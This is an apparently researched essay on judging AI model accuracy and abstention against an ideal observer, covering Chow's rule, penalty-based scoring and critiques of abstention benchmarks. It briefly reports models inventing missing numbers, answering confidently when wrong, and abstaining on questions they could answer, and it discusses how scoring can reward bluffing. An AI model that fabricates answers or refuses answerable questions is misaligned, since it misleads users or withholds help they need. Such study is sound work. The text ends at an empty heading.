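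It named 63.3% of the ordinary pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Normal training gave 95.3% and 96.6%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some misleading changes instead exploit quirks of one classifier, which Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed for. Those changes would not give an ideal observer any useful information.

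*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether we would use such patterns ourselves if we could recognise them. A tester should care more about whether the patterns would still predict the answer where people will use the model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns connected with an object's recognisable features from artefacts of the dataset. A fine texture in real fur should still appear in a photograph from a different camera, but a trace of the software that compressed all the cat pictures in the dataset may not.

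A tester can avoid this problem by stating the permitted information and the population before calculating the optimum. For the blurred medicine label, a tester might write: "The observer receives the pixels of the label and the name of the medicine, but not the file name. It knows how often pharmacies sell each dose. The photographs come from customers' phones." Someone who disagrees with one of these choices can change it and recalculate the optimum.

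### Where the input begins

An image goes through several stages before a model answers. The company that runs the model may shrink the image. An encoder then turns it into image tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a language model processes these together with the question. A tester can find where information is lost by calculating the best performance possible with the information available at each stage, as Geisler did for the eye, while keeping the task, prior and background knowledge the same.

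The table shows an invented example in which the task is to choose which of two samples contains a signal. Each row's share of information kept is the square of the ratio of its d' to the d' in the row above.

| Point of measurement | d' | Accuracy | Information kept from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer, original file | 4.0 | 99.8% | – |
| Ideal observer, resized image | 2.0 | 92% | 25% |
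| Ideal observer, encoder output | 1.6 | 87% | 64% |
| The model's own answers | 1.0 | 76% | 39% |

The model's efficiency is 0.25 × 0.64 × 0.39, or about 6%, relative to the original file, and 0.64 × 0.39, or about 25%, relative to the resized image. A customer who uploads the file cares about the 6%, while an engineer deciding whether to retrain the language model needs the 39%.

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) measured how much detail is lost when an image is resized for a model. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel drone photograph is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. OpenAI's default setting rejects the photograph. The paper also tested how tall printed letters must be for a model to read a five-character code half of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters 4.2 pixels tall in an image 1,024 pixels wide, but 12.0 pixels tall in one 8,000 pixels wide.

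They then cut each photograph into up to nine tiles and sent these with an overview of the whole picture. On 601 questions about small details, this raised the accuracy of two Claude and two Gemini models by 11.1 to 14.5 points. For Sonnet 5.5, the gain was 17.2 points on photographs that the service would have shrunk and 5.3 points on those it would have delivered at full size. Shrinking can't explain the 5.3-point gain, so Sonnet must also have used some of the full-size pictures badly.

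People can also lose information before they start looking. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs, Kang and colleagues found that participants choosing between two options were right only 60.6% of the time under the best viewing conditions. The published human score is 98.95%. The researchers suggest that some details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. In a comparison on V\*, a model can therefore have more available information than the people it is said to outperform.

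Measuring what information survives the encoder requires looking inside the model. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to name the object in a photograph from a model's internal state at the image tokens. The probes did well on sharp photographs and worse as the blur increased. Chen also gave the models sharp photographs with a text saying that they had poor eyesight. The probes still identified the object as well as they had without the text, and the models kept naming it. When the photographs were actually blurred, the probability that four open models assigned to the right object fell from about 95% to between 5% and 10%, close to guessing among 16 categories.

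So real blur reduced the information that the probes could find at the image tokens, while a description of blur did not. Chen took these measurements inside the language model, slightly after the encoder's output, and they don't show whether the blur destroyed the information or the encoder failed to extract it. To find out, the tester would also have to estimate the optimum for the blurred pixels. A failed probe proves little, because information can be present in a form too complicated for a simple classifier, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains.

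A successful probe is stronger evidence. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count for an edited picture, Zhou and colleagues' probes favoured the true count at some middle layer in about half the cases. Some of these successes probably occurred by chance because the search covered many layers, but the result suggests that the model often extracted the right number and then failed to use it. Better image reading wouldn't correct such errors.

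The number of tokens is a poor measure of information. Lan and colleagues deleted 75% of the image tokens at random, and two models lost only about 3% of their accuracy on questions about which objects a picture contains. The encoder had already mixed information from different parts of the picture, so the remaining tokens may have described nearly the whole picture.

### When the answer is there but nobody can work it out

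An ideal observer has unlimited time to calculate. Suppose someone gives a system the product of two very large primes and asks for the last digit of the smaller one. The product has only one pair of prime factors, so it determines the answer, and Bayes accuracy is 100%. But if the primes are large enough, no publicly known method could find them on an ordinary computer in a practical time, and RSA encryption relies on this. The last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a real system would be right about 25% of the time. A Bayes gap of 75 points would be correct, but it wouldn't help anyone improve the system.

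Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure for such cases. The tester chooses a family V of predictors, such as all programs that run within a second. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve on the answer Y when it has the input X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without the input. Then

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

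If the family V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, it can be much lower. For example, an encrypted message may contain all the information in the original yet provide almost no usable information to someone without the key.

Calculation can therefore create usable information, although the data processing inequality shows that it can't create information in the ordinary sense. Suppose two switches, a and b, are each set at random to 1 (up) or 0 (down), and a lamp is on when exactly one of them is up. Together, the switches provide one bit of information about the lamp. But a predictor that can only add up separate evidence from each switch can't use that information, because neither switch alone provides any information about the lamp. If the predictor also receives a third input, c, which is 1 when both switches are up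 and 0 otherwise, it can be right every time, because a + b − 2c is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, even though c can be calculated from the switches.

Usable information is an average over cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for a single case, which means that seeing the input made the prediction worse. In the conference example, the conference rejects 65% of all submissions. An observer that sees only that a = 1 lowers its probability of rejection from 65% to 40%. If the conference rejects that submission anyway, the measure for that case is −0.70 bits, even though the observer made perfect use of a.

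Testers can abuse the choice of V. If V contained only the model under test and predictors that ignore the input, the model would look optimal as long as it beat those predictors. The tester should choose V for an independent reason, such as how much time or memory users have.

A related idea in AI research is bounded optimality, which Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian set out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They ask which program, of all those that can run on a given machine, earns the highest expected payoff. The best program may give some answers that an ideal observer would not, because a better method would take too long. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths (2020) apply similar reasoning to people in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, which treats thinking as something with a cost:

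value of a method = expected payoff − cost of the computation

Suppose an observer can't calculate probabilities but can imagine outcomes at random, each with its true probability, and then choose the one it imagined most often. If one of two answers has a probability of 90%, the observer will be right 82% of the time after imagining one outcome, 88% after three and 89% after five. If a right answer scores 1 and each imagined outcome subtracts 0.02, the average scores are 0.80, 0.82 and 0.79, so three outcomes are best. An observer that stops there is about 2 percentage points below Bayes accuracy, but imagining more outcomes would lower its average score.

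The limited optimum supplements the unlimited one. Bayes accuracy, the unlimited optimum, shows whether the input contains the answer, and the limited optimum shows whether a system of a given size and speed could find it. If the two are far apart, a faster method or more computing time might help, but a better photograph might not.

### Can a flexible prior excuse any mistake?

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis objected in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012) that claims of optimality are too flexible. They also thought that simpler theories often predict the data just as well. Rahnev and Denison made the same objection about flexibility six years later.

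Mathematics gives them some support. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald showed that, under fairly general conditions, a decision rule is the best one for some prior unless another rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Payoffs add more freedom. With two possible answers, an ideal observer chooses A when

evidence for A over B × prior odds of A over B × (penalty for missing A / penalty for missing B) > 1

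An observer's answers depend only on the product of how likely it thinks each possibility is and how bad it considers missing it. An observer that thinks A is ten times as likely as B therefore gives the same answers as one that thinks they are equally likely but considers missing A ten times as bad as missing B.

Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied the same year that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood what such models are for. They wrote that researchers rarely claim that people are optimal, and use the models mainly to understand why people behave as they do. Bowers and Davis answered that many researchers do appear to claim optimality, and doubted the value of models that explain only the purpose of a behaviour.

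The reply is a reasonable defence of a research method, but it doesn't help a tester who has to judge whether an answer is right. The tester needs a prior that doesn't come from the answers under test. For the three-legged ostrich, someone could defend "two" by assuming that the model had an extreme prior, but that assumption can be tested. Suppose the model favours "two" over "three" by 20 to 1 when it has only the question, and its evidence from the picture favours "three" by 1,000 to 1. It should then favour "three" by 50 to 1. If it still says "two" and both mistakes have the same penalty, no one can defend the answer with a prior that is consistent with the model's own probabilities.

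The right prior for real photographs is often uncertain, but the tester can calculate how much that matters. If a blurred image is nine times as likely to come from a 15 mg label as from a 75 mg label, "15 mg" is the more probable answer unless the 75 mg dose is more than nine times as common. Two testers could disagree a great deal about how often pharmacies sell each dose and still agree on which answer is more probable.

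## When is it correct to abstain?

Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on its chance of being right and on the value of a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer. If "15 mg" is the more probable dose on a label but has only a 60% chance of being right, a patient may be better off hearing that the label is unreadable.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out the rule for machines that read printed characters, which poor printing or noise in the machine can corrupt. Let p be the probability that the observer's best answer is right. Answering pays better than abstaining if

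p · (payoff if right) + (1 − p) · (payoff if wrong) > payoff for abstaining

Solving for p gives the answer threshold:

p > (payoff for abstaining − payoff if wrong) / (payoff if right − payoff if wrong)

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3 and abstaining scores 0. The threshold is then (0 + 3) / (1 + 3) = 0.75. If an observer gives four answers, each with exactly this probability of being right, its expected score is 3 points from three right answers minus 3 from one wrong answer, the same as if it had abstained. If the other two scores stay the same, a penalty of L for a wrong answer gives a threshold of L / (1 + L).

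Chow also considered a machine that may abstain on only a fixed share of characters and must make as few errors as possible on the rest. The same rule works here, because the machine then abstains on the characters it is most likely to get wrong.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the machine abstains at each threshold. In the conference example with b hidden, the ideal observer is wrong 25% of the time if it always answers. Raising its threshold above 0.6 makes it abstain whenever a = 1, which is half of all submissions. It would have been wrong on 40% of those, so errors fall by 20 points, to 5% of submissions. Raising the threshold above 0.9 makes it abstain on the other half too, where 10% of its answers would have been wrong, and this removes the last 5 points of error. A tester could add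 up these steps to get the error rate without an answer key. The result is correct only if the observer's probabilities are correct, so a real error rate above the calculated one is a sign of overconfidence.

Chow's rule covers abstaining because of uncertainty. A model may also decline because a request is dangerous, and Ravikumar (2026) argues in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that tests should score such refusals separately.

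### The conference example with a penalty

With b hidden and a penalty of 3, the ideal observer abstains when a = 1. Its best answer in that case, "accepted", has a 0.6 chance of being right and would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. When a = 0, it answers "rejected", which has a 0.9 chance of being right and earns 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 on average. Each case makes up half of all submissions, so the observer earns an average of 0.3 per submission.

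Suppose a calibrated model cannot use a and has only the conference's 65% rejection rate to go on. Since 0.65 is below the threshold, it always abstains and scores 0. An overconfident model with the same information always answers "rejected" and scores 0.65 − 3 × 0.35 = −0.4 on average.

The overconfident model scores 0.7 below the ideal observer. Perfect judgement about when to abstain would raise its score by 0.4, to the own-evidence optimum of 0. The remaining 0.3 is the distance between the own-evidence optimum and the input optimum, and it comes from information the model did not use.

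The division changes with the penalty.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer threshold | Ideal observer earns | Calibrated model earns | Overconfident model earns | Lost through unused information | Lost through failing to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |

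With a penalty of 1, the overconfidence does no harm, because a calibrated model would also answer every time. With a penalty of 9, the information in a doesn't help, because even the ideal observer can do no better than abstain. The whole shortfall then comes from bad judgement about when to answer.

A third kind of model reads a correctly but is so cautious that it abstains on every question. With a penalty of 3 it earns 0, the same as the calibrated model that cannot use a, which also abstains on every question. A tester can tell them apart by making both answer everything, in which case the cautious model gets 75% right and the other gets 65%. The cautious model needs better judgement about when to answer, and the other needs to read its input better.

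### Three standards for a correct abstention

Some tests mark each abstention as right or wrong, which requires a standard. A tester could call an abstention correct if people can't answer the question, if the model would probably be wrong, or if the probability of the ideal observer's best answer is below the threshold. The table applies each standard to photographs of medicine labels, with a threshold of 0.75.

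| What people do | Model's chance of being right | Ideal observer's chance | Human standard | Model standard | Ideal standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say they can't read it | 95% | 98% | Abstain | Answer | Answer |
| Say they can't read it | 60% | 98% | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |
| Read it correctly | 60% | 99% | Answer | Abstain | Answer |
| All confidently read "15 mg", though "75 mg" is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Answer | Abstain | Abstain |

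Training a model by the human standard would teach it to withhold the dose in the first row, even though its answer would almost certainly be right. In the last row, the training would reward a confident answer that is wrong half the time. The model would also have to learn which labels people can read, a different skill from reading the labels itself.

The model standard gives the best decision for the model as it is, so a user who relies on that model today would want it to follow this standard. As a training target, the standard has a serious weakness, because a model that can read nothing would get full marks for abstaining on everything. It can also become outdated. If a developer trains a model to abstain on the labels it misreads today, the model may keep abstaining after it becomes able to read them.

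The ideal standard doesn't depend on human or model ability, but a model can follow it perfectly only if it can detect when it is missing something. A model that sees only blur can't determine whether a better reader would see "15 mg".

The ideal observer has at least as much information as a weaker model and earns at least as much on average over all inputs, but its extra information can make it correct to abstain on an input that the weaker model should answer. Suppose the penalty in the conference example is 1.75, which gives a threshold of about 0.64. The calibrated model that can't use a has a 0.65 chance of being right if it answers "rejected", so it should give that answer every time. When a = 1, the ideal observer knows that "rejected" has a 40% chance of being right and "accepted" has a 60% chance, so it abstains.

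### Is an avoidable abstention an error?

In the second row of the table, the model abstains on a label that an ideal observer could read. People disagree about whether this is an error.

One reason to penalize avoidable abstentions is that they can hurt users. A patient who can't get the dose from a readable label is worse off, even if the model's caution was sensible. A test that doesn't penalize any abstention by a weak model also gives its developer no reason to improve the model. And some avoidable abstentions are bad decisions even given the model's own evidence, as when the cautious model reads a and still doesn't answer.

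On the other hand, a model with a 60% chance of being right about a dose made the best decision available to it by abstaining. The patient can still ask a pharmacist, which someone given a confident wrong dose would have no reason to do. The ideal observer may also rely on calculations that no real system could finish, such as factoring the product of two large primes. In such cases, it is unfair to call an abstention avoidable unless the tester's optimum has realistic limits on computation.

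Penalizing avoidable abstentions can also teach a model to bluff. Suppose the tester in the conference example keeps the penalty of 3 for wrong answers and also deducts 1 point whenever a model abstains but the ideal observer would have answered. The ideal observer answers when a = 0, so a model that always abstains now loses 0.5 points per submission on average. Always answering "rejected" still loses only 0.4. A model that can't use a would therefore score better by bluffing, although abstaining was clearly better under the original payoffs.

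The original payoffs already penalize avoidable abstentions. Each time a model abstains when a = 0, it misses the 0.6 points that the ideal observer would have earned. This gives the developer a reason to teach the model to use a, without rewarding the model for guessing before it can. An avoidable abstention should therefore count as a loss compared with the optimum, but carry no extra penalty. It is a bad decision only if the model's own evidence was strong enough to answer.

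### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the confidence threshold for answering is 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under such scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up facts.

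An ideal observer would guess on these tests too, so a model that guesses on them isn't showing bad judgement. But developers choose and train models by their scores on these tests, so users get a model that guesses when errors have serious consequences.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state a threshold t and a matching penalty of t / (1 − t). (Their examples mistakenly give a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where the formula gives 3.) They call a model "behaviourally calibrated" if it answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. A tester can check this by measuring how often the model is right and wrong at each threshold, without asking it for probabilities.

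In a later study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows how two OpenAI models responded when the question came with no scoring rule and when it came with a rule that wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Model | Scoring rule | Right | Wrong | No answer |
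|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | No penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told that there is no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini scores higher.

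When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, and only about 9% of these extra answers were right. With no stated rule, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. So it had been right to abstain on the extra questions, at least for any threshold above 9%. But it had still answered too many questions for a penalty of 1, under which its 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong give a score below zero.

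Kalai and colleagues then tested a consistency check on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rule, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.43 to 0.52. These numbers imply that the check removed about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred questions. Only about a third of the removed answers were right, so abstaining on them was correct under Chow's rule at a threshold of 0.5, but an accuracy score reflects only the 10-point loss.

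With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. They would have scored 0 by always abstaining, so at least the points they lost below zero came from failing to abstain. Nobody has calculated an ideal observer for SimpleQA, so we can't tell from the scores how much the models also lost by making poor use of what they had learned.

### Why one threshold is not enough

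The earlier table of penalties shows why scoring with a single penalty can mislead. With a penalty of 1, the overconfident model gets the same score as the calibrated one, and with a penalty of 9, a model that never answers gets the same score as the ideal observer. Ravikumar proposes publishing scores across the whole range of thresholds, so that readers can look up the result that matches how harmful an error would be for them.

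The threshold is enough to describe any set of scores in which a right answer scores higher than abstaining and abstaining scores at least as high as a wrong answer. Adding the same number to all three scores, or multiplying them by the same positive number, doesn't change how models rank. Scoring 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining therefore ranks models the same way as scoring 1, 0 and 0.75.

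Ravikumar applied this to published SimpleQA results for models from 2024. The table shows three of the eight models, with scores in points per hundred questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
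| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Of the eight models, o1-preview ranks first with a penalty of 1 but fifth with a penalty of 2, where Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first. Only 23% of Claude 3 Sonnet's answers were right, compared with 47% of o1-preview's, but it lost fewer points because it answered fewer questions. A model scores better than it would by never answering only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds the threshold, and no model met that condition at either penalty. When all the models score below zero, ranking them mostly rewards answering few questions, so a published table should always include the score for never answering.

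These models also weren't told about the penalties, which Ravikumar applied afterwards, and might have answered less often if they had been. Re-scoring old answers measures how useful a model's usual way of answering is at each penalty. Stating the penalty in the question, as Kalai and colleagues do, measures whether the model can change how it answers. Both are worth measuring, since users rarely state a penalty.

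### Why models abstain on the wrong cases

A model can abstain exactly as often as it should and still choose the wrong cases. Researchers call a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough a selective classifier, and the share of cases it answers its coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such systems with a reference that answers every case it would get right before any it would get wrong. If A is the system's accuracy when it answers everything and c is its coverage, the reference has

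accuracy = 1 if c ≤ A, and A / c if c > A

They show that a system falls below this reference by at most the sum of five terms. These are the Bayes error on the cases the system answers, the limits of the model, a poor ordering of cases by confidence, chance variation in a small sample, and practical faults such as test data unlike the training data or incomplete training.

The reference assumes that no answer is uncertain, so it is not an ideal observer. In the conference example with b hidden, the ideal observer is right 75% of the time at full coverage, so the formula allows 100% accuracy at a coverage of one half. At that coverage, the ideal observer does best by answering only when a = 0, and it is right 90% of the time. To reach 100%, it would have to know which of its answers the hidden factors will make wrong. The missing 10 points are all Bayes error, and a tester who overlooked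 this would count them against the ideal observer.

Rabanser and Papernot also found that correcting a model's stated confidence does little to close the gap. A correction that turns every 99% into 90% and every 80% into 60% leaves the cases ranked in the same order of confidence, so the model still abstains on the same ones first. In their tests on photographs in 100 categories, a standard correction made the stated confidence more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changed the order.

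Calibration still matters for abstention. A badly placed cut-off can't lower a model's score under their measure, which fixes how many cases the model answers, but it can when answers have payoffs. Suppose a model in the conference example gives the best answer for each value of a, but states 99% confidence when a = 0 and 80% when a = 1. Both figures are above 0.75, the cut-off for a penalty of 3, so the model always answers and earns 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. Correcting the figures to 90% and 60% makes it abstain when a = 1 and earn the full 0.3.

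If the same model were more confident when a = 1 than when a = 0, an order-preserving correction couldn't help. At best, the corrected model would state 75% every time, which is perfectly calibrated and exactly at the threshold, so it would earn 0 on average whether it answered or abstained. To abstain well, a model must therefore rank cases correctly and put the cut-off in the right place, much as detecting a signal requires both sensitivity and a good cut-off.

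The gap also grew when Rabanser and Papernot tested models on more heavily corrupted photographs. They take this as evidence that models become confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. That is plausible, but corruption also raises the Bayes error, which would widen the gap even for an ideal observer.

### "Unanswerable" is a matter of degree

Tests often sort questions into answerable and unanswerable ones. These labels make sense only with a threshold, because losing information gradually lowers the probability that the best answer is correct. For a submission with a = 1 and b hidden, that probability is 0.6, so the question is worth answering if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, but not if it is 3.

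A missing fact isn't enough to make a question unanswerable either. When a = 0, b is just as hidden, but "rejected" is still right 90% of the time. *Audit-of-Understanding*, by Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025), describes a method in which a language model lists the facts a problem requires, checks which ones the question supports, and reasons only from those. If a critical fact is missing, the model gives a conditional answer or explains why it can't give an exact one. Limiting this to critical facts matters because a model that stopped at every missing fact would abstain on many questions it could answer with high confidence.

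Ravikumar distinguishes questions that no system could answer in the given situation from questions that a particular model can't answer. "What time is it in this village?" is a question of the first kind if the model has no clock or other tool. Testers can grade abstentions on such questions without knowing anything about the model. Even then, someone who has to guess whether it is day or night there has some evidence, because people ask more questions by day.

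Whether to abstain also depends on how precise an answer must be. Suppose a departure time in a photographed timetable has a 49% chance of being 14:03, a 49% chance of being 14:08, and a 2% chance of being something else. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering 14:03 is 0.49 − 3 × 0.51 = −1.04. "Between 14:03 and 14:08" is right 98% of the time and also tells a traveller what they would want to know. If the tester gives it half a point when it is right, its expected score is 0.5 × 0.98 − 3 × 0.02 = 0.43, which is much better than abstaining.

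Stating probabilities preserves more information than abstaining. A reader who is told "60% accepted" can apply their own threshold, but from "I cannot tell" they learn only that the model's best answer fell below a threshold someone else chose. Kalai and colleagues note that stating probabilities can sound absurd, as when someone claims to be 1/365 certain of a person's birthday. When many answers are about equally likely, abstaining loses almost no information.

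### When asking for more information beats abstaining

A model that talks with a user can often ask for what is missing, such as a sharper photograph. Asking is worthwhile if

average best payoff after the reply − best payoff now > cost of asking

In the conference example, suppose a = 1, the penalty is 3, and the user can look up b. If b = 1, acceptance is certain and the observer earns 1. If b = 0, "rejected" is right 80% of the time and earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. Asking earns 0.6 on average, compared with 0 for abstaining, so the observer should ask unless the inconvenience to the user outweighs 0.6 points.

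When a = 0, asking for b gains nothing. The observer would earn 0.2 if b = 1 and 1 if b = 0, an average of 0.6, the same as it earns by answering "rejected" without asking. The reply would make it more or less confident but would never change its answer. A question is worth asking only if some possible reply would change what the observer does.

Asking also can't help if nobody has the missing information. The factor r never appears in any version of the input, so an observer that is uncertain only because of r must answer or abstain. To abstain usefully, an observer would tell the user whether more input could help. A patient who reads "I can't tell from this photograph, but a closer one might show it" can take another photograph, while one who reads "the printing has worn off" knows that another photograph won't help.

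The user's reply is less valuable if it may be wrong. If the user reports b correctly only 80% of the time, a report of b = 1 raises the probability of acceptance to 0.84, and answering earns an average of 0.36. After a report of b = 0, "rejected" is only 64% likely, so the observer abstains. The average gain from asking falls from 0.6 to 0.18.

A weaker model should sometimes ask in cases where an ideal observer wouldn't need to. The calibrated model that can't use a would ask for b every time, including when a = 0, and would earn 0.3 per submission before subtracting the penalty for asking. The extra questions are a nuisance, and a model that read better wouldn't need them, but they are far better for the user than a bluff.

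Asking also makes sense when a question is ambiguous. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. If both meanings are equally likely and the model knows both answers, choosing one has an expected score of 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = −1, and abstaining scores 0. Asking which one the user means scores 1 minus a penalty for asking. The model could also answer for both kinds of phone, which saves the user a turn. Conventional scoring gives no credit for asking, so a model that asks gets the same mark as one that answers about the wrong kind of phone.

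## By what standard do current tests judge abstention?

Seven recent studies test whether AI models can tell when they lack the information to answer, and none of them calculates what an ideal observer would do with the same inputs. In the studies of text, people or programs decide in advance which questions have no answer. In the studies of damaged images, researchers mostly find the level of damage at which the model's own accuracy collapses and expect the model to abstain from that level on.

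### Questions labelled as unanswerable

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Every question has a label for whether the model should abstain, but the labels come from very different sources.

| Questions | Reason to abstain | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | The facts before the final question are missing | A program that deletes them |
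| Medical cases | The patient's details are missing | The researchers, who remove them |
| Questions about a scientific paper | The paper does not contain the answer | The dataset's annotators |
| Moral dilemmas | People accept no single choice | The dataset's makers |
| Recent facts | The answer changed after the models' training | A comparison of two dated answer lists |

A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer, for example by expressing doubt, asking for details or correcting a false assumption. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judges whether each response abstains, and it was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. The main score is the share of questions on which the tested model abstained, out of those where it should have. Scores ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknowable answers to nearly zero on the medical cases.

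The best-known result concerns reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on maths and science. On one set of maths problems, letting s1.1 think for longer made it more accurate on complete problems but less likely to abstain on incomplete ones. The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but not in their final answers, and in some chains they invented numbers to replace those deleted from the problems.

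We can call that a failure without knowing the exact optimum. No amount of reasoning can recover the numbers deleted from a school maths problem, and an answer based on invented ones will almost never be right. Multiple-choice questions are less clear-cut, because the best guess among four options is right at least a quarter of the time. Abstaining is certain to be correct only if the penalty for a wrong answer is high enough, and AbstentionBench has no stated penalty.

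The labels for recent facts have a more serious problem, because they depend on hindsight. Suppose a model can correctly name who ran 100 companies at the date of the first answer list, and five have a new boss by the date of the second. Each of the model's answers has a 95% chance of still being right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, answering all 100 questions earns 95 − 15 = 80 points, so an ideal observer with the same information would answer them all. Under the labels, five of those answers would count as failures to abstain. The observer could add that its information may be out of date, which counts as abstaining, but it would have no reason to add this only to those five.

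Kirichenko and colleagues also rejected one candidate dataset, a modified version of Natural Questions, which is a collection of web searches. Its makers considered some of the questions unanswerable from the accompanying text, but many of these could be answered without any text.

### Whether the supplied text is enough

Many AI systems search for documents and pass them to a language model together with the user's question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the documents sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. The answer need not be true, so applying the definition doesn't require an answer key. Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. The researchers then used Gemini to label three larger datasets, so the main experiment relies on a language model's labels to determine whether the documents are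 sufficient.

When Gemini had rated the documents insufficient, leading models of the time still answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases. Joren and colleagues think this is mainly because the models already knew many of the answers from training. Some other questions were yes-or-no, which a guess gets right half the time. Sometimes the documents supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. In one case, the documents named the actor who voiced Mickey Mouse and mentioned a video game called *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*, and the model had to infer that the game was about Mickey Mouse.

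An ideal observer would use all of this. One of the paper's examples of insufficient context pairs the question "What country does Ali live in?" with the text "Ali lives in Paris". The context counts as insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. But the French city has roughly 80 times as many people. Without any other clue, "France" has about a 99% chance of being right, and the observer should give that answer unless the penalty for a mistake is very high.

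Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient can be a poor policy. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, a model that is right on 62% of such questions scores at least 24 points per hundred, even if all its other responses are wrong. Abstaining every time scores zero. Joren and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when it should abstain. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of right answers by up to 10 percentage points on the questions the model still answered.

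They also found that models abstain less when they receive documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. An ideal observer would also abstain less with more information, so the drop is a fault only if the new answers are wrong too often.

A more controlled way to obtain the label is to remove evidence whose importance is known. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave language models 300 real claims, each with evidence from fact-checkers mixed with passages about other claims. In a second condition, they removed the fact-checkers' evidence and left only the unrelated passages. The models still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims. The researchers don't treat all of these verdicts as errors, because a model may remember a claim from its training. Guessing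 can also score well. In the same group's earlier study, giving the same verdict every time was right more often than the model was.

With the full evidence, a 9-billion-parameter model was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. A test that only withheld evidence would have missed this loss of correct answers.

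### Right answers lost to caution

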